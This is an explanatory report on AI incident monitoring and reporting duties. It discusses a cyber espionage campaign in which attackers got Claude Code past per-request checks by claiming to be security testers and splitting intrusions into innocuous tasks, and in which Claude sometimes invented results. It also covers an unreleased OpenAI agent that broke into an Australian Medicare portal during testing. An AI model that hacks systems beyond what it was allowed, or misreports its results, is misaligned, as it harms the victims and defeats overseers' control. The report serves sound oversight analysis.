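Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people mainly approved the important decisions.

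The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. A check on individual requests would probably have allowed most of them, and Anthropic eventually detected the attackers because their activity was sustained. It spent the next ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts and notifying victims, and published a report on the attack on 13 November.

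Monitoring revealed a new scenario for cyber offence, a risk any signatory would already have listed. In cases Anthropic had found that June, people had still directed the intrusions closely. A provider could use this change to revise its scenarios and to estimate when a model might carry out such attacks alone. Claude also sometimes invented results or claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, which limited the danger.

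The evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which could see only what happened on its own service. If the group also used another developer's model, or a downloaded one, Anthropic would not have known. Anthropic told industry partners what it had found, and for a similar model, that information would count as a warning under Measure 7.6. It has continued to publish reports on misuse, and its September 2026 report covers more than 30 tracked groups.

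#### The Medicare portal

The third model had not been released. On 18 June 2026, US time, OpenAI asked an agent it was evaluating without the usual safeguards to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. The agent then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

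Nobody noticed the breach until OpenAI reviewed old training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there found the message a day and a half later, and the Prime Minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

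The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also accepted that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, which means that user complaints and the victim's own monitoring might have missed it.

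If the Code's five-day deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, 24 days before it wrote to Australia. It is doubtful that the deadline applied, because the victim was outside the EU, the breach may not have been "serious", and the status of unreleased research models is in dispute. Even if it did, Commitment 9 would have required OpenAI to report to the AI Office and perhaps to national regulators, but not to tell the victim.

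Post-market monitoring wouldn't have covered the agent either, since it starts only when a model goes on the market. Commitment 9, however, applies throughout a model's life. A provider that monitors its customers' conversations closely but its own tests loosely will therefore have a gap in its monitoring during tests, when its models have the fewest safeguards.

OpenAI has since started to monitor models in training in real time, with an alarm that goes off if a model uses the internet in an unauthorised way. Kwon said this had allowed the company to notify the government of New South Wales of another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic told the same hearing it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government sites and found none.

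An alarm detects only what its designers thought to prohibit, so providers will still need to search old logs. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on one such search, covering about 50 petabytes of data, and it had notified over 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Few smaller providers could afford a search on that scale, and some may no longer have the data. The Code requires signatories to keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, but it sets no minimum period for keeping ordinary logs, which is where OpenAI found this incident.
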